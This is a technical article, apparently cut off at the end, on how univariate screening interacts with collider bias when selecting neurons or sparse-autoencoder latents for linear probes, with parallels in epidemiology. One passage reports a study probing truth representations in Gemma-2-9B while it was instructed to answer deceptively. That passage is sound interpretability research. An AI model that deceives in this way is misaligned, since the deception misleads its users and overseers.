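# Univariate screening before probing and collider bias in the selection of neurons and features

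## Probes, univariate screening and causal units

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the internal activity of a neural network, usually to find out whether that activity carries information about some property of the input, such as whether a film review is favourable. If the probe predicts the property well on inputs outside its training set, the network contains that information. Researchers often also want to know which parts of the network carry the information, so they look at the parts that receive large weights in the probe. A modern language model has so many parts that researchers commonly first use univariate screening to discard most of them, examining each part alone and keeping those that vary with the property. Collider bias is a false association that appears between two independent causes when an analyst holds their common effect fixed. The question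 here is whether screening protects a probe from this bias or introduces it.

### Neurons, latents and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a series of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Inside the perceptron, a matrix multiplies the incoming vector, and a fixed nonlinear function then acts on each of the resulting numbers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "neuron" only for one of those numbers after the nonlinear function has acted. They restrict the term because the function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates preferred axes,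 and a single one may well mean something by itself. The vector that runs between layers has no preferred axes, since one could rotate it, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get essentially the same model.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Gurnee and colleagues give a toy example of 100 neurons, each of which responds both to some aspect of Python code and to some aspect of romance novels. A text is almost never both, so the rest of the network can use context to distinguish the two. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out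 that neurons with several meanings can arise even when the network has enough neurons to give every property its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector $h$, computes a much longer vector $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, and rebuilds the original as $Dz$. In the standard version, training minimises

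$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero on any given input. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $D$ is its direction. Researchers hope that a latent will correspond to a single concept more often than a neuron does.

The literature tends to call all of these things "features", which is confusing because definitions of the word differ. Gurnee and colleagues use it for a recognisable property of the input. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour, so their definition includes a causal claim. We can use the neutral word "unit" for a single neuron or latent whose activation serves as a predictor, and "label" for whatever the probe has to predict.

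### The linear probe

Most probes are linear. For a label $y$ that is 0 or 1 and units with activations $x_1, \dots, x_p$, a logistic probe estimates

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p)}} .$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the intercept $b$ and the weights $w_j$ that make the training labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. An $L_1$ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, sets many of them to exactly zero, so the fit itself also selects variables.

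Raising $x_j$ by one, while every other unit in the probe stays the same, adds $w_j$ to the log-odds that $y=1$. A weight therefore describes a unit's association with the label given the other units in the probe, and adding or removing another unit can change its size or even its sign. A screening score describes the marginal association, with no other unit held fixed. A unit can be associated with the label marginally but not given the other units, or the reverse.

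### The two-stage procedure

Suppose a researcher wants the units for sentiment in one layer of a model.

1. She collects texts with labels, runs the model on each, and records the activation of every unit, either at the last token or averaged over the text.
2. She scores each unit by its association with the label, ignoring all the others.
3. She keeps the $k$ units with the best scores, or all units whose association passes a significance test.
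4. She fits a multivariate probe, typically logistic, on the units she has kept.
5. She reads the units with sizeable weights as "the sentiment units".

The last step is an interpretation, and nothing in the first four steps guarantees it.

The simplest score is the difference of class means,

$$s_j = \bar{x}_j^{+} - \bar{x}_j^{-},$$

where the bars denote averages over the positive and the negative examples. Ranking usually goes by its absolute value. The score depends on the scale of the unit. Take one unit that averages 10 on positive texts and 9 on negative ones with a standard deviation of 10, and another that averages 0.5 and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first has the larger difference, though the second separates the classes almost perfectly.

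A t-test corrects for this by dividing by the noise:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar{x}_j^{+} - \bar{x}_j^{-}}{\sqrt{s_{+}^2/n_{+} + s_{-}^2/n_{-}}} ,$$

with $s_{\pm}^2$ the variances within each class and $n_{\pm}$ the numbers of examples. With 100 texts in each class, the two units above get values of about 0.7 and 35. Gurnee and colleagues use the F-statistic from an analysis of variance, which for two classes is the square of the equal-variance version of $t$. A test also supplies a natural cut-off, but the cut-off has to allow for the number of tests. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with no relation to the label at all, about 820 would pass at the 5% level by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here demands a p-value below roughly 0.000003.

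AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}_j = P(X_j^{+} > X_j^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X_j^{+} = X_j^{-}) .$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect ranking. Researchers use it to grade whole probes, and *PEAK* (2026) applies it to single latents, comparing prompts that do and do not involve nudity. A latent is zero on most inputs, so many examples tie. A latent that fires on a tenth of the positive examples and on no negative ones gets an AUROC of only 0.55, even though every example it fires on is positive.

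Mutual information measures dependence of any shape:

$$I(X_j;Y) = \sum_{y}\int p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\,dx .$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when the unit and the label are independent, so it can detect dependence that a difference of means, a t statistic and AUROC all miss. Suppose a unit takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often on positive texts and stays at 0 on negative texts. Its activation determines the label completely, but its difference of means is zero, its t is about zero and its AUROC is 0.5. A linear probe could not use that unit alone, so the extra sensitivity is of limited use here. Mutual information is also slow to estimate from continuous activations.

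In practice, the choice of score seems to matter little for prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing neurons across more than 100 labels and seven models, refitting a probe each time. They measured each probe's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds).

| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Runtime in seconds |
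| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of an $L_1$ probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal subset search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Among the non-random methods, the $L_1$ probe, which evaluates neurons jointly, selects the worst single neuron but the best set of eight. Presumably it favours neurons that complement one another over neurons that do well alone. To save computation, every method selected only from neurons that had already passed a difference-of-means filter, so the table does not show what a joint method would select from the full layer.

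### Why researchers screen

The first practical reason for such a filter is to save compute. The models in the comparison have between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons each, and the largest has 16,384 in every layer. Finding the best eight neurons in a layer that size by brute force would mean comparing about $10^{29}$ subsets. Gurnee and colleagues cut each layer to its top 1,024 neurons before running any compute-intensive method. Screening saves even more compute with latents. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) selects latents by difference of means from a dictionary of about half a million, and notes that this saves compute.

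Labels are also scarce. To study data scarcity, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 2 to 1,024 examples in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with dictionaries of 16 thousand to a million latents. When units outnumber examples, a logistic probe can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Many different sets of weights then fit equally well, and the regularization penalty determines which set training selects. Cutting the candidates to 16 or 128, as Kantamneni and colleagues do, greatly reduces this problem and leaves a list short enough for a person to inspect.

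None of these reasons concerns causation, but even a screen adopted purely for speed can change which units appear causal.

### Two meanings of "causal unit"

Calling a surviving unit causal can mean either that the label influences the unit or that the unit influences the model's output. To test the first claim, an experimenter changes the input, for example by rewriting a favourable review as an unfavourable one and leaving everything else alone. If the unit's activation changes, the unit encodes the concept. To test the second, the experimenter overwrites the unit's activation in the middle of the computation. If the output changes, the model uses the concept, or at least the unit.

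"Encoded" often has a weaker sense in the literature, in which it is enough that a probe can predict the label. Barez and colleagues use it that way when they list "P is encoded" among the conclusions that probing can support and "the model uses P" among those it cannot. The weaker sense leaves the first causal claim open too, as a short argument in Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, makes clear. Let $T$ be the target concept and $N$ a nuisance, some other property that may go along with it, both coded 0 or 1. Compare the scores

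$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0<\alpha<1 .$$

$s_2$ is at least 1 on every positive example and at most $\alpha$ on every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes, even if $T$ stays fixed.

The effect is large in real probes. Klein trained probes to detect sentiment towards the service in restaurant reviews, using data in which sentiment towards the food matched it 90% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, editing only the food sentiment moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the two service classes, among probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one. When the two sentiments were uncorrelated in the training data, the shift fell to between 2% and 28% among the near-best probes. Much of what a probe appears to find in a model can therefore come from the probe's training data.

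For the gap between encoding and use, the cleanest example is a network small enough to check by hand. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe one that adds three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. It has three hidden units, each a weighted sum of the digits, and the output is a weighted sum of the units:

$$u_1 = i+j, \qquad u_2 = i+j+k, \qquad u_3 = k, \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot u_1 + 1\cdot u_2 + 0\cdot u_3 .$$

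Only the second unit has an output weight other than zero.

The first unit of this network encodes $i+j$ but does not affect the output, because its output weight is zero. Probing suggests that the network first adds $i$ and $j$ and then adds $k$, since a probe recovers $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit and $k$ perfectly from the third. Changing the first unit's value shows that the network does not work this way. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. If the network added $k$ to the first unit's value, replacing that unit's 3 with 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6.

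The two-stage procedure would make the same mistake. Let the label be whether $i+j$ is at least 10, with the digits drawn independently and uniformly. The first unit has an AUROC of 1, the second about 0.90 and the third exactly 0.5. A researcher who kept only the top unit would discard the unit that produces the output and keep one that has no effect on it. Ranking by difference of class means would not separate the first two units, which tie at 6.67. The label does influence the first unit, so it is correct to call that unit causal in the encoding sense, but wrong to claim that the model uses it to produce the output.

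Trained networks show the same gap, though less starkly. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked 16,384 latents once by how closely each latent's direction aligns with the probe's weights, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to the latent. Only 22 latents appeared in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing latents that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on one half of the data and measured the effect on the other, the first group flipped 12% of the answers and the probe-only group flipped 8.5%. Latents that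 rank high only for the probe therefore have less influence on the answers on average, but they still have some.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that nesting depth and distance can be decoded from small transformers that process sequences of brackets, but that removing the directions that carry them has almost no effect on performance. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer positions in image models where swapping activations changes the model's count, although probes recover little about the count from them. A screen that keeps only what predicts the label could miss these positions.

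Null results from removing a unit must be interpreted carefully, however. Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, and the model's answers changed very little. They could not tell whether the model had computed the fact earlier or whether other neurons compensated. The zero weight in the adding network is visible, but in a language model other units may be able to replace one that seems unused.

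### Where the screen comes in

Epidemiologists face a similar choice when they build molecular signatures, which are weighted sums of molecular measurements that track an exposure such as diet or alcohol. They too regress one variable on many others, and some screen first. Wu and Viallon (2026) conclude in *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures* that collider bias can arise when researchers don't screen, and that screening can reduce it.

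Wu and Viallon's conclusion assumes that the exposure influences the molecules and not the reverse. They use "causal" only in the encoding sense, where a causal feature is one that the exposure influences, and their causal graph has no later outcome for the features to affect. For neural networks, the corresponding questions are whether an unscreened probe gives weight to units that the label does not influence, and whether a univariate screen excludes those units. Answering them would not establish whether the model uses the remaining units.

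## Colliders, d-separation and what conditioning means

Wu and Viallon's conclusion depends on which variables become associated when an analyst holds others fixed. Causal graphs provide a rule for working this out. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ directly influences $Y$, so an experimenter who changed $X$ while keeping the other variables in the graph unchanged would change the distribution of $Y$. The arrows never form a loop. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, also require the graph to include every common cause of any two of its variables, even unmeasured ones.

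### Chains, forks and colliders

A path is any route from one variable to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. Three consecutive variables on a path can form a chain, a fork or a collider. In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) illustrate all three with examples from student life.

In a chain, $X \to M \to Y$, $X$ affects $Y$ through $M$. Finals season changes the number of students on campus, which changes boba tea sales, so finals season and tea sales are associated. The association disappears among days with the same number of students on campus. In a fork, $X \leftarrow C \to Y$, $C$ is a common cause of $X$ and $Y$. A heavy courseload raises coffee consumption and lowers grades, so students who drink more coffee have worse grades even if coffee does no harm. This association also disappears among students with the same courseload.

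Conditioning on a collider, $X \to S \leftarrow Y$, has the opposite effect. Procrastination and test anxiety both lower exam grades. Suppose they are otherwise unrelated. Among students with low grades, those who didn't procrastinate are more likely to be anxious, because their low grades must have another cause. Conditioning on the common effect has created an association that does not exist among students in general.

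*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) gives an even simpler example, in which a bell rings whenever at least one of two coins lands heads. Once the bell has rung, three equally likely outcomes remain, and the first coin shows heads in two of them. If the second coin shows tails, the first must be heads, but if the second shows heads, the first is heads with probability one half. Neither coin affects the other, but someone who has heard the bell can learn about one by looking at the other.

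The same thing happens in a probe. Let $E$ be the label and $U$ a nuisance, such as the topic of the text, independent of each other and each with mean 0 and variance 1. Two units respond to them:

$$A_1 = E + U, \qquad A_2 = U + V,$$

where $V$ is independent noise with variance 1. The graph is $E \to A_1 \leftarrow U \to A_2$. The label influences $A_1$ and does not influence $A_2$, so in the encoding sense $A_2$ is a non-causal unit. It is also independent of the label. Yet a linear regression of $E$ on both units gives

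$$\begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{2}{3} \\ -\tfrac{1}{3} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix holds the variances and covariance of the two units, and the vector on its right holds their covariances with $E$. The regression explains a share $R^2 = 2/3$ of the label's variance. $A_2$ has a nonzero weight because $A_1$ contains the label plus noise from $U$, and subtracting some of $A_2$ removes part of that noise (statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor variable). A univariate screen drops $A_2$, since its covariance with $E$ is zero. The regression on $A_1$ alone then has weight 1/2 and $R^2 = 1/2$. It predicts worse, but it uses only a unit that the label influences.

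The same is true of a logistic probe. Suppose the label is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and $U$ and $V$ are normally distributed. The best probe on both units has log-odds $4A_1 - 2A_2$, so its weights are in the same ratio as before, and it classifies 92% of texts correctly. The best probe on $A_1$ alone has log-odds $2A_1$ and classifies 84% correctly.

### The d-separation rule

For longer paths and larger graphs, the general rule is d-separation. A set $Z$ of variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

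- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in $Z$;
- the path has a collider such that neither the collider nor any variable it influences, directly or through others, is in $Z$.

$Z$ d-separates $X$ and $Y$ if it blocks every path between them. A path that $Z$ does not block is open, and an open path generally makes $X$ and $Y$ associated given $Z$.

In the example, the only path between $E$ and $A_2$ runs through a collider at $A_1$ and a fork at $U$. We can test the clause about a collider's descendants by adding a unit from a later layer, $A_3 = A_1 + {}$noise, where the noise again has variance 1.

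| Other predictors in the regression of $E$ | Path between $E$ and $A_2$ | Weight of $A_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Blocked at $A_1$ | 0 |
| $A_1$ | Open | −1/3 |
| $A_3$, a descendant of $A_1$ | Open | −1/5 |
| $U$, an ancestor of $A_1$ | Blocked at $A_1$ and at $U$ | 0 |
| $A_1$ and $U$ | Blocked at $U$ | 0 |

Holding $A_3$ fixed opens the path because $A_3$ carries information about $A_1$. The resulting association is weaker than when $A_1$ itself is held fixed, because the information is noisier. In a medical example from Hernán and colleagues, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and doctors prescribe a diuretic to patients diagnosed with it. Among people who take the drug, the variant and smoking are associated, even though each affects the prescription only through the disease.

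Conditioning on an ancestor of a collider, by contrast, cannot open a path at that collider. Someone who knows $U$ but not $A_1$ knows one term of a sum but not the total, and so learns nothing about the other term. The ancestor may still be a collider on another path, as units in the early layers of a network often are.

Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, proved that d-separation is sound, meaning that it yields only valid independences. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, state the theorem that it is also complete, meaning that no further independence holds in every distribution that fits the graph. Those proofs concern probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues found that the proofs did little to explain why the conditions on paths are the right ones. They modelled each variable as a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own error term.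 Using the proof assistant Rocq, they then proved that d-separation is equivalent to a condition on how values propagate through these functions, with no probabilities involved.

### The Markov condition and faithfulness

Going from a graph to data requires the Markov condition, by which each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Equivalently, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

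$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

In the example, $A_2$ is independent of $E$ and $A_1$ once $U$ is known. The condition explains why the graph has to show common causes that nobody measured. A researcher who left out $U$ and drew no arrow between $A_1$ and $A_2$ would predict that the two units are independent, but their correlation is 1/2.

Inferring a graph from data requires faithfulness, the assumption that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. Two effects that cancel exactly would violate it. For example, let $X = E + N_1$ and $Z = E - X + N_2$, with independent noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$. The label $E$ raises $Z$ directly and lowers it by the same amount through $X$, so $Z = N_2 - N_1$, which is independent of $E$. Changing $E$ while holding $X$ fixed would change $Z$, but a univariate screen would discard $Z$ however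 much data it used.

In *On the Logic of Causal Models*, Geiger and Pearl (2013) showed that every graph has at least one distribution with exactly the independences the graph implies, so faithfulness is possible for any graph. Whether a given system satisfies it is an empirical question. The usual argument for assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be a coincidence. This argument is weaker for a neural network, because training adjusts the coefficients jointly and could favour some cancellations.

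*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) explains that, given both assumptions, a univariate screen and a multivariate probe test different statements about the graph. The univariate test checks whether the empty set d-separates a unit from the label, while a unit's relevance in the full probe depends on whether all the other units together do. $A_2$ is irrelevant by the univariate test but relevant in the full probe, and neither result is a statistical error.

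### The Markov blanket and regression weights

The Markov blanket of the label is the smallest set of variables that, when held fixed, makes the label independent of all the others. In a fully observed graph, it consists of the label's parents, its children and its co-parents (the other causes of its children). Co-parents are included because holding a shared child fixed opens a path between them and the label.

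In the example, $E$ has no parents, one child ($A_1$) and one co-parent ($U$). If some unit recorded $U$ exactly, a regression on $A_1$, $U$ and $A_2$ would recover the label perfectly as $A_1 - U$ and give $A_2$ zero weight. Without such a unit, the smallest sufficient set among the available predictors is $A_1$ and $A_2$, with $A_2$ as a noisy substitute for $U$.

An ideal regression, with unlimited data and no penalty on the weights, finds this set. For normally distributed variables, *KL-BSS* (2023) proves that the predictors with non-zero coefficients in any chosen group of candidates are exactly the blanket within that group. This is because a predictor's coefficient is zero if and only if the label is independent of it given the other predictors in the group.

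For linear causal models, the algebra makes the role of co-parents explicit. Let $\Theta$ be the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the variables, label included. The weight of variable $j$ in the regression of variable $i$ on all the rest is $-\Theta_{ij}/\Theta_{ii}$. *Learning Large Causal Structures from Inverse Covariance Matrix via Sparse Matrix Decomposition* (2022) gives the off-diagonal entries as

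$$\Theta_{ij} = \sum_{k} \frac{b_{i \to k}\, b_{j \to k}}{v_k} - \left(\frac{b_{i \to j}}{v_j} + \frac{b_{j \to i}}{v_i}\right),$$

where $b_{i \to j}$ is the direct effect of $i$ on $j$ and $v_j$ is the variance of the noise in $j$. The sum runs over the children that $i$ and $j$ share, and the terms in brackets come from an arrow between them. If they have neither an arrow nor a shared child, the entry is zero and so is the weight. *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation* (2013) proves that this holds for any linear causal model, whether or not its noise is normal.

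The formula reproduces the weight of $-1/3$. With $U$ unmeasured, the variances and covariances of $E$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the same as if $A_2$ fed directly into $A_1$:

$$A_1 = E + \tfrac{1}{2}A_2 + N, \qquad \text{Var}(N) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In this version $E$ and $A_2$ have no arrow between them and share one child, so their entry is $(1 \times \tfrac{1}{2})/\tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. The diagonal entry for $E$ is $1 + 1/\tfrac{1}{2} = 3$, so the weight is $-1/3$. We therefore cannot tell from a regression whether a unit influences $A_1$ or only shares a cause with it.

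Terms of opposite sign can also cancel and hide a real child. If $X = E + N_1$ and $Y = E + X + N_2$, and all noise has variance 1, the arrow from $E$ to $X$ contributes $-1$ and the shared child $Y$ contributes $+1$, so regressing $E$ on $X$ and $Y$ gives $X$ a weight of zero. *Local Causal Discovery with Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2024) shows that if we assume no such cancellations occur, the non-zero entries match the graph's arrows and shared children exactly, even with feedback loops.

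Even without any cancellation, the blanket differs from the set of units that the label influences. It includes co-parents, which the label does not influence, and leaves out units that the label influences only through other units in the probe. For example, in a chain $E \to X \to Y$, holding $X$ fixed makes $Y$ uninformative about $E$.

### Adjusting, filtering rows and dropping columns

A probing dataset is a table with a row for each text and a column for each unit. An analyst can adjust for a unit, filter the rows by its value, or drop its column. Only adjusting and filtering condition on the unit, though people loosely call all three "controlling" or "selecting".

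Adjusting for $A_1$ means including it as a predictor, so that the weight of $A_2$ describes an association among texts with the same $A_1$. A multivariate probe adjusts each unit for all the others, so the researcher cannot choose only the adjustments that make causal sense. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading all the coefficients of such a model as comparable effects. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model applies the same adjustment set to every variable, although for some of them that set may contain colliders.

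Filtering rows conditions on a variable without any regression. As Munafò and colleagues point out, adjusting for a variable is equivalent to looking within a subpopulation that shares one value of it. In the example, with all variables normal, the slope of $E$ on $A_2$ among texts that share a value of $A_1$ is $-1/3$, whatever that value is. This is the same as the weight in the joint regression, and the correlation is $-0.58$. A coarser filter has a weaker effect, and among texts with $A_1 > 0$ the correlation is about $-0.30$. A univariate screen on those rows would keep $A_2$. Researchers run the same risk when they screen any interpretability dataset that was filtered by the model's behavior.

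Dropping the column for $A_2$ leaves every text in the table. The joint distribution of $E$ and $A_1$ does not change, and $A_2$ still varies from text to text. The weight of $A_1$ changes from 2/3 to 1/2 because it now measures the association of $A_1$ with the label across all values of $A_2$. If the analyst drops $A_1$ instead, the weight of $A_2$ changes from $-1/3$ to 0 because the regression no longer holds the collider fixed.

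Univariate screening drops columns, so it conditions on nothing and cannot by itself create collider bias. The bias arises in the multivariate fit, when the probe includes both $A_1$ and $A_2$. The screen prevents it by removing $A_2$ beforehand.

Removing a column can still expose a bias that the column was suppressing. Suppose again that one unit records $U$ exactly, and that the probe contains $A_1$, $U$ and $A_2$. The weight of $A_2$ is then zero. Dropping only $U$ changes that weight to $-1/3$, because including $A_1$ opens the path at the collider and $U$ no longer blocks it further along. An ideal screen would drop both $U$ and $A_2$, since both are independent of the label, so it would not expose this bias.

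With finite data, some irrelevant units will also pass a screen by chance. Hernán and colleagues distinguish such chance associations, which shrink as the sample grows, from structural ones, which remain. With more texts, $A_2$ would be less likely to pass a screen, but its weight in the unscreened regression would converge to $-1/3$.

### Berkson's bias

Epidemiologists use the term "selection bias" only for problems with how rows are selected, while "feature selection" in machine learning means choosing columns. Berkson (1946) described the classic case of selection bias in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. If two unrelated diseases both bring people to hospital, they can be associated among hospital patients, because admission is a collider.

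Real data confirmed it only about thirty years later. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) used household interviews that recorded illnesses and recent hospital stays in random samples of the general population. The counts for respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement were as follows.

| Diseases | People in the sample | In hospital in the previous six months | Share in hospital |
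| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Respiratory only | 207 | 15 | 7% |
| Bones and movement only | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9% |

The odds ratio compares the odds of having one disease between people with and without the other, and equals 1 when there is no association. It was 1.06 in the whole sample and 4.06 among those who had been in hospital. A researcher with only the hospital records would have concluded that the diseases are associated. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the bias was in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 1.89 in the whole sample and 0.37 among those who had been in hospital. The hospital figures are imprecise because only five people in that group had both conditions in the first comparison, and only one did in the second.

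The problem persists in current research. In *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*, limiting the comparison group to people who had undergone medical imaging raised the group's share of people with type 1 diabetes. As a result, diabetes appeared to be associated with fewer tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder.

### What determines the size of the bias

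People with both diseases were in hospital about three times as often as anyone else in the first comparison, and less often than people with either condition alone in the fatigue comparison. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, show that this combined effect determines the bias. Let $S = 1$ mean that a person is in the selected sample, and write the log-probability of selection as

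$$\log P(S=1 \mid X, Y) = \delta_0 + \delta_1 X + \delta_2 Y + \delta_3 XY .$$

For a binary outcome $Y$, the odds ratio in the selected sample equals the true odds ratio multiplied by $e^{\delta_3}$. The separate effects $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ do not affect it. In Sackett's first comparison, the proportions of people in hospital give a factor of 3.82, which raises the odds ratio from 1.06 to 4.06.

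Gkatzionis and colleagues checked the result in a British family study, using associations between six traits of mothers and the sex of their children. Chance determines sex at conception, so most of these associations should be near zero. By the time the children were 20, only 22% of the sons and 36% of the daughters returned a questionnaire. All six traits predicted who took part, but only education and smoking showed clear signs of bias. For education, the coefficient moved from −0.018 in the full sample to 0.116 among participants, a change of 0.134, which is close to the estimated interaction $\delta_3$ of 0.133.

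Two causes can be independent in the selected sample and still be associated among those left out. Suppose each of two independent diseases doubles the chance of admission to hospital, from 10% to 20%, and having both raises it to 40%. The effects multiply, so $\delta_3$ is zero and the diseases are independent among patients. The chances of staying out of hospital are 90% with neither disease, 80% with one and 60% with both. These effects do not multiply, so the diseases are associated among people who are not admitted, with an odds ratio of 0.84. Hernán and colleagues show that conditioning on a common effect always creates an association at one or more of its levels. They also show why a graph cannot give the sign of the association. Among the cases, the causes become negatively associated if either is enough to produce the effect, and positively associated if the effect requires both.

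The unit $A_1 = E + U$ seems to contain no interaction at all, since it simply adds its causes. But the interaction that matters is in the log-probability of the collider's value. In the equivalent version where $A_2$ feeds into $A_1$, with normal noise of variance 1/2, the log-density of observing $A_1 = a$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\left(a - E - \tfrac{1}{2}A_2\right)^2 .$$

Expanding the square produces a term $-E A_2$, an interaction of $-1$. For a continuous outcome, Gkatzionis and colleagues find that the bias is $\delta_3$ times the outcome's residual variance. Here the square also contains a term in $E^2$, which reduces the relevant variance to the $1/3$ that remains once both units are known. The product is again $-1 \times 1/3 = -1/3$. A neuron also sums weighted inputs before applying its nonlinear function, so a label and a nuisance can become associated given its activation even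 when the network never multiplies them.

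## Screening in the study of molecular signatures

Researchers build a molecular signature by regressing an exposure, such as diet or drinking, on molecular measurements, usually from blood, even though they believe the exposure influences the molecules. A probe has the same form, with the label in place of the exposure and the units in place of the molecules.

Signatures have two main uses. As biomarkers, they can supplement questionnaires, in which people often misreport what they eat or drink. They can also point to the biological processes through which an exposure leads to disease. Wu and Viallon argue that a signature for the second use, and to some extent for the first, should contain only molecules that the exposure influences.

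### Why some studies screen and others do not

In *Metabolomic Profiling of Long‐Term Weight Change* (2017), Menni, Migaud and colleagues measured 280 metabolites (small molecules involved in metabolism) in 3,176 British women and compared them with the change in each woman's body mass index (BMI) over the previous 8.6 years on average. They first screened the metabolites one at a time, and thirty passed a Bonferroni-corrected test. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression with an $L_1$ penalty, to these thirty, and it kept seven. Four of the seven replicated in a German sample.

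Beyene, Giles and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic phenotyping of BMI to characterize cardiometabolic risk*, instead entered all 575 lipids they had measured in 10,339 Australian adults into a ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting any to exactly zero. Together with age and sex, the lipids explained 60.4% of the variance in BMI. A screen would have removed few lipids, since 505 of the 575 were individually associated with BMI. In *Profound Perturbation of the Metabolome in Obesity Is Associated with Health Risk* (2019), which Wu and Viallon count among the studies that screened, nearly a third of the metabolites were associated with changes in BMI.

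Practice differs even between studies with nearly identical data. Two recent studies each started from 251 blood measurements in the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British adults. *WCRF/AICR dietary adherence-associated metabolic bridge phenotypes and incident lung cancer risk* kept the 150 measurements most correlated with a diet score, to reduce dimensionality, and then used an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, to select 27 for a signature of diet. *Association of the metabolic signature of sleep patterns with breast cancer risk* applied an elastic net to all 251 measurements to build a signature of sleep.

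Some researchers run univariate tests but ignore the results when building the signature. In *Metabolomic signatures connect and mediate sedentary time-driven mortality risk*, 191 of 249 metabolites were individually associated with sedentary time, but the elastic net selected 35 from all 249. In contrast, *Circulating metabolomic signatures of ultra-processed and minimally processed food intake* restricted the elastic net to metabolites that passed a false-discovery-rate test, which limits the expected share of false positives among the metabolites that pass.

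Wu and Viallon found no clear guidance on which procedure is better. The usual argument for screening was computational, as it is for probes. Wu and Viallon instead asked which molecules each procedure would select if the sample were unlimited.

### The assumptions

Let $E$ be the exposure, $M_1, \dots, M_p$ the molecules, and $N$ the vector of measured molecules. Some molecules may be unmeasured. The only other variables in the graph are $W$, which are common causes of the exposure and the molecules, and $\nu$, which influence molecules but not the exposure. The children of $E$ are the molecules it influences directly, and its descendants, $\text{De}(E)$, are those it influences directly or through other molecules.

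Wu and Viallon assume the following:

- No molecule influences the exposure.
- The researcher has measured all of $W$ and adjusts for it. The $\nu$ variables are usually unmeasured.
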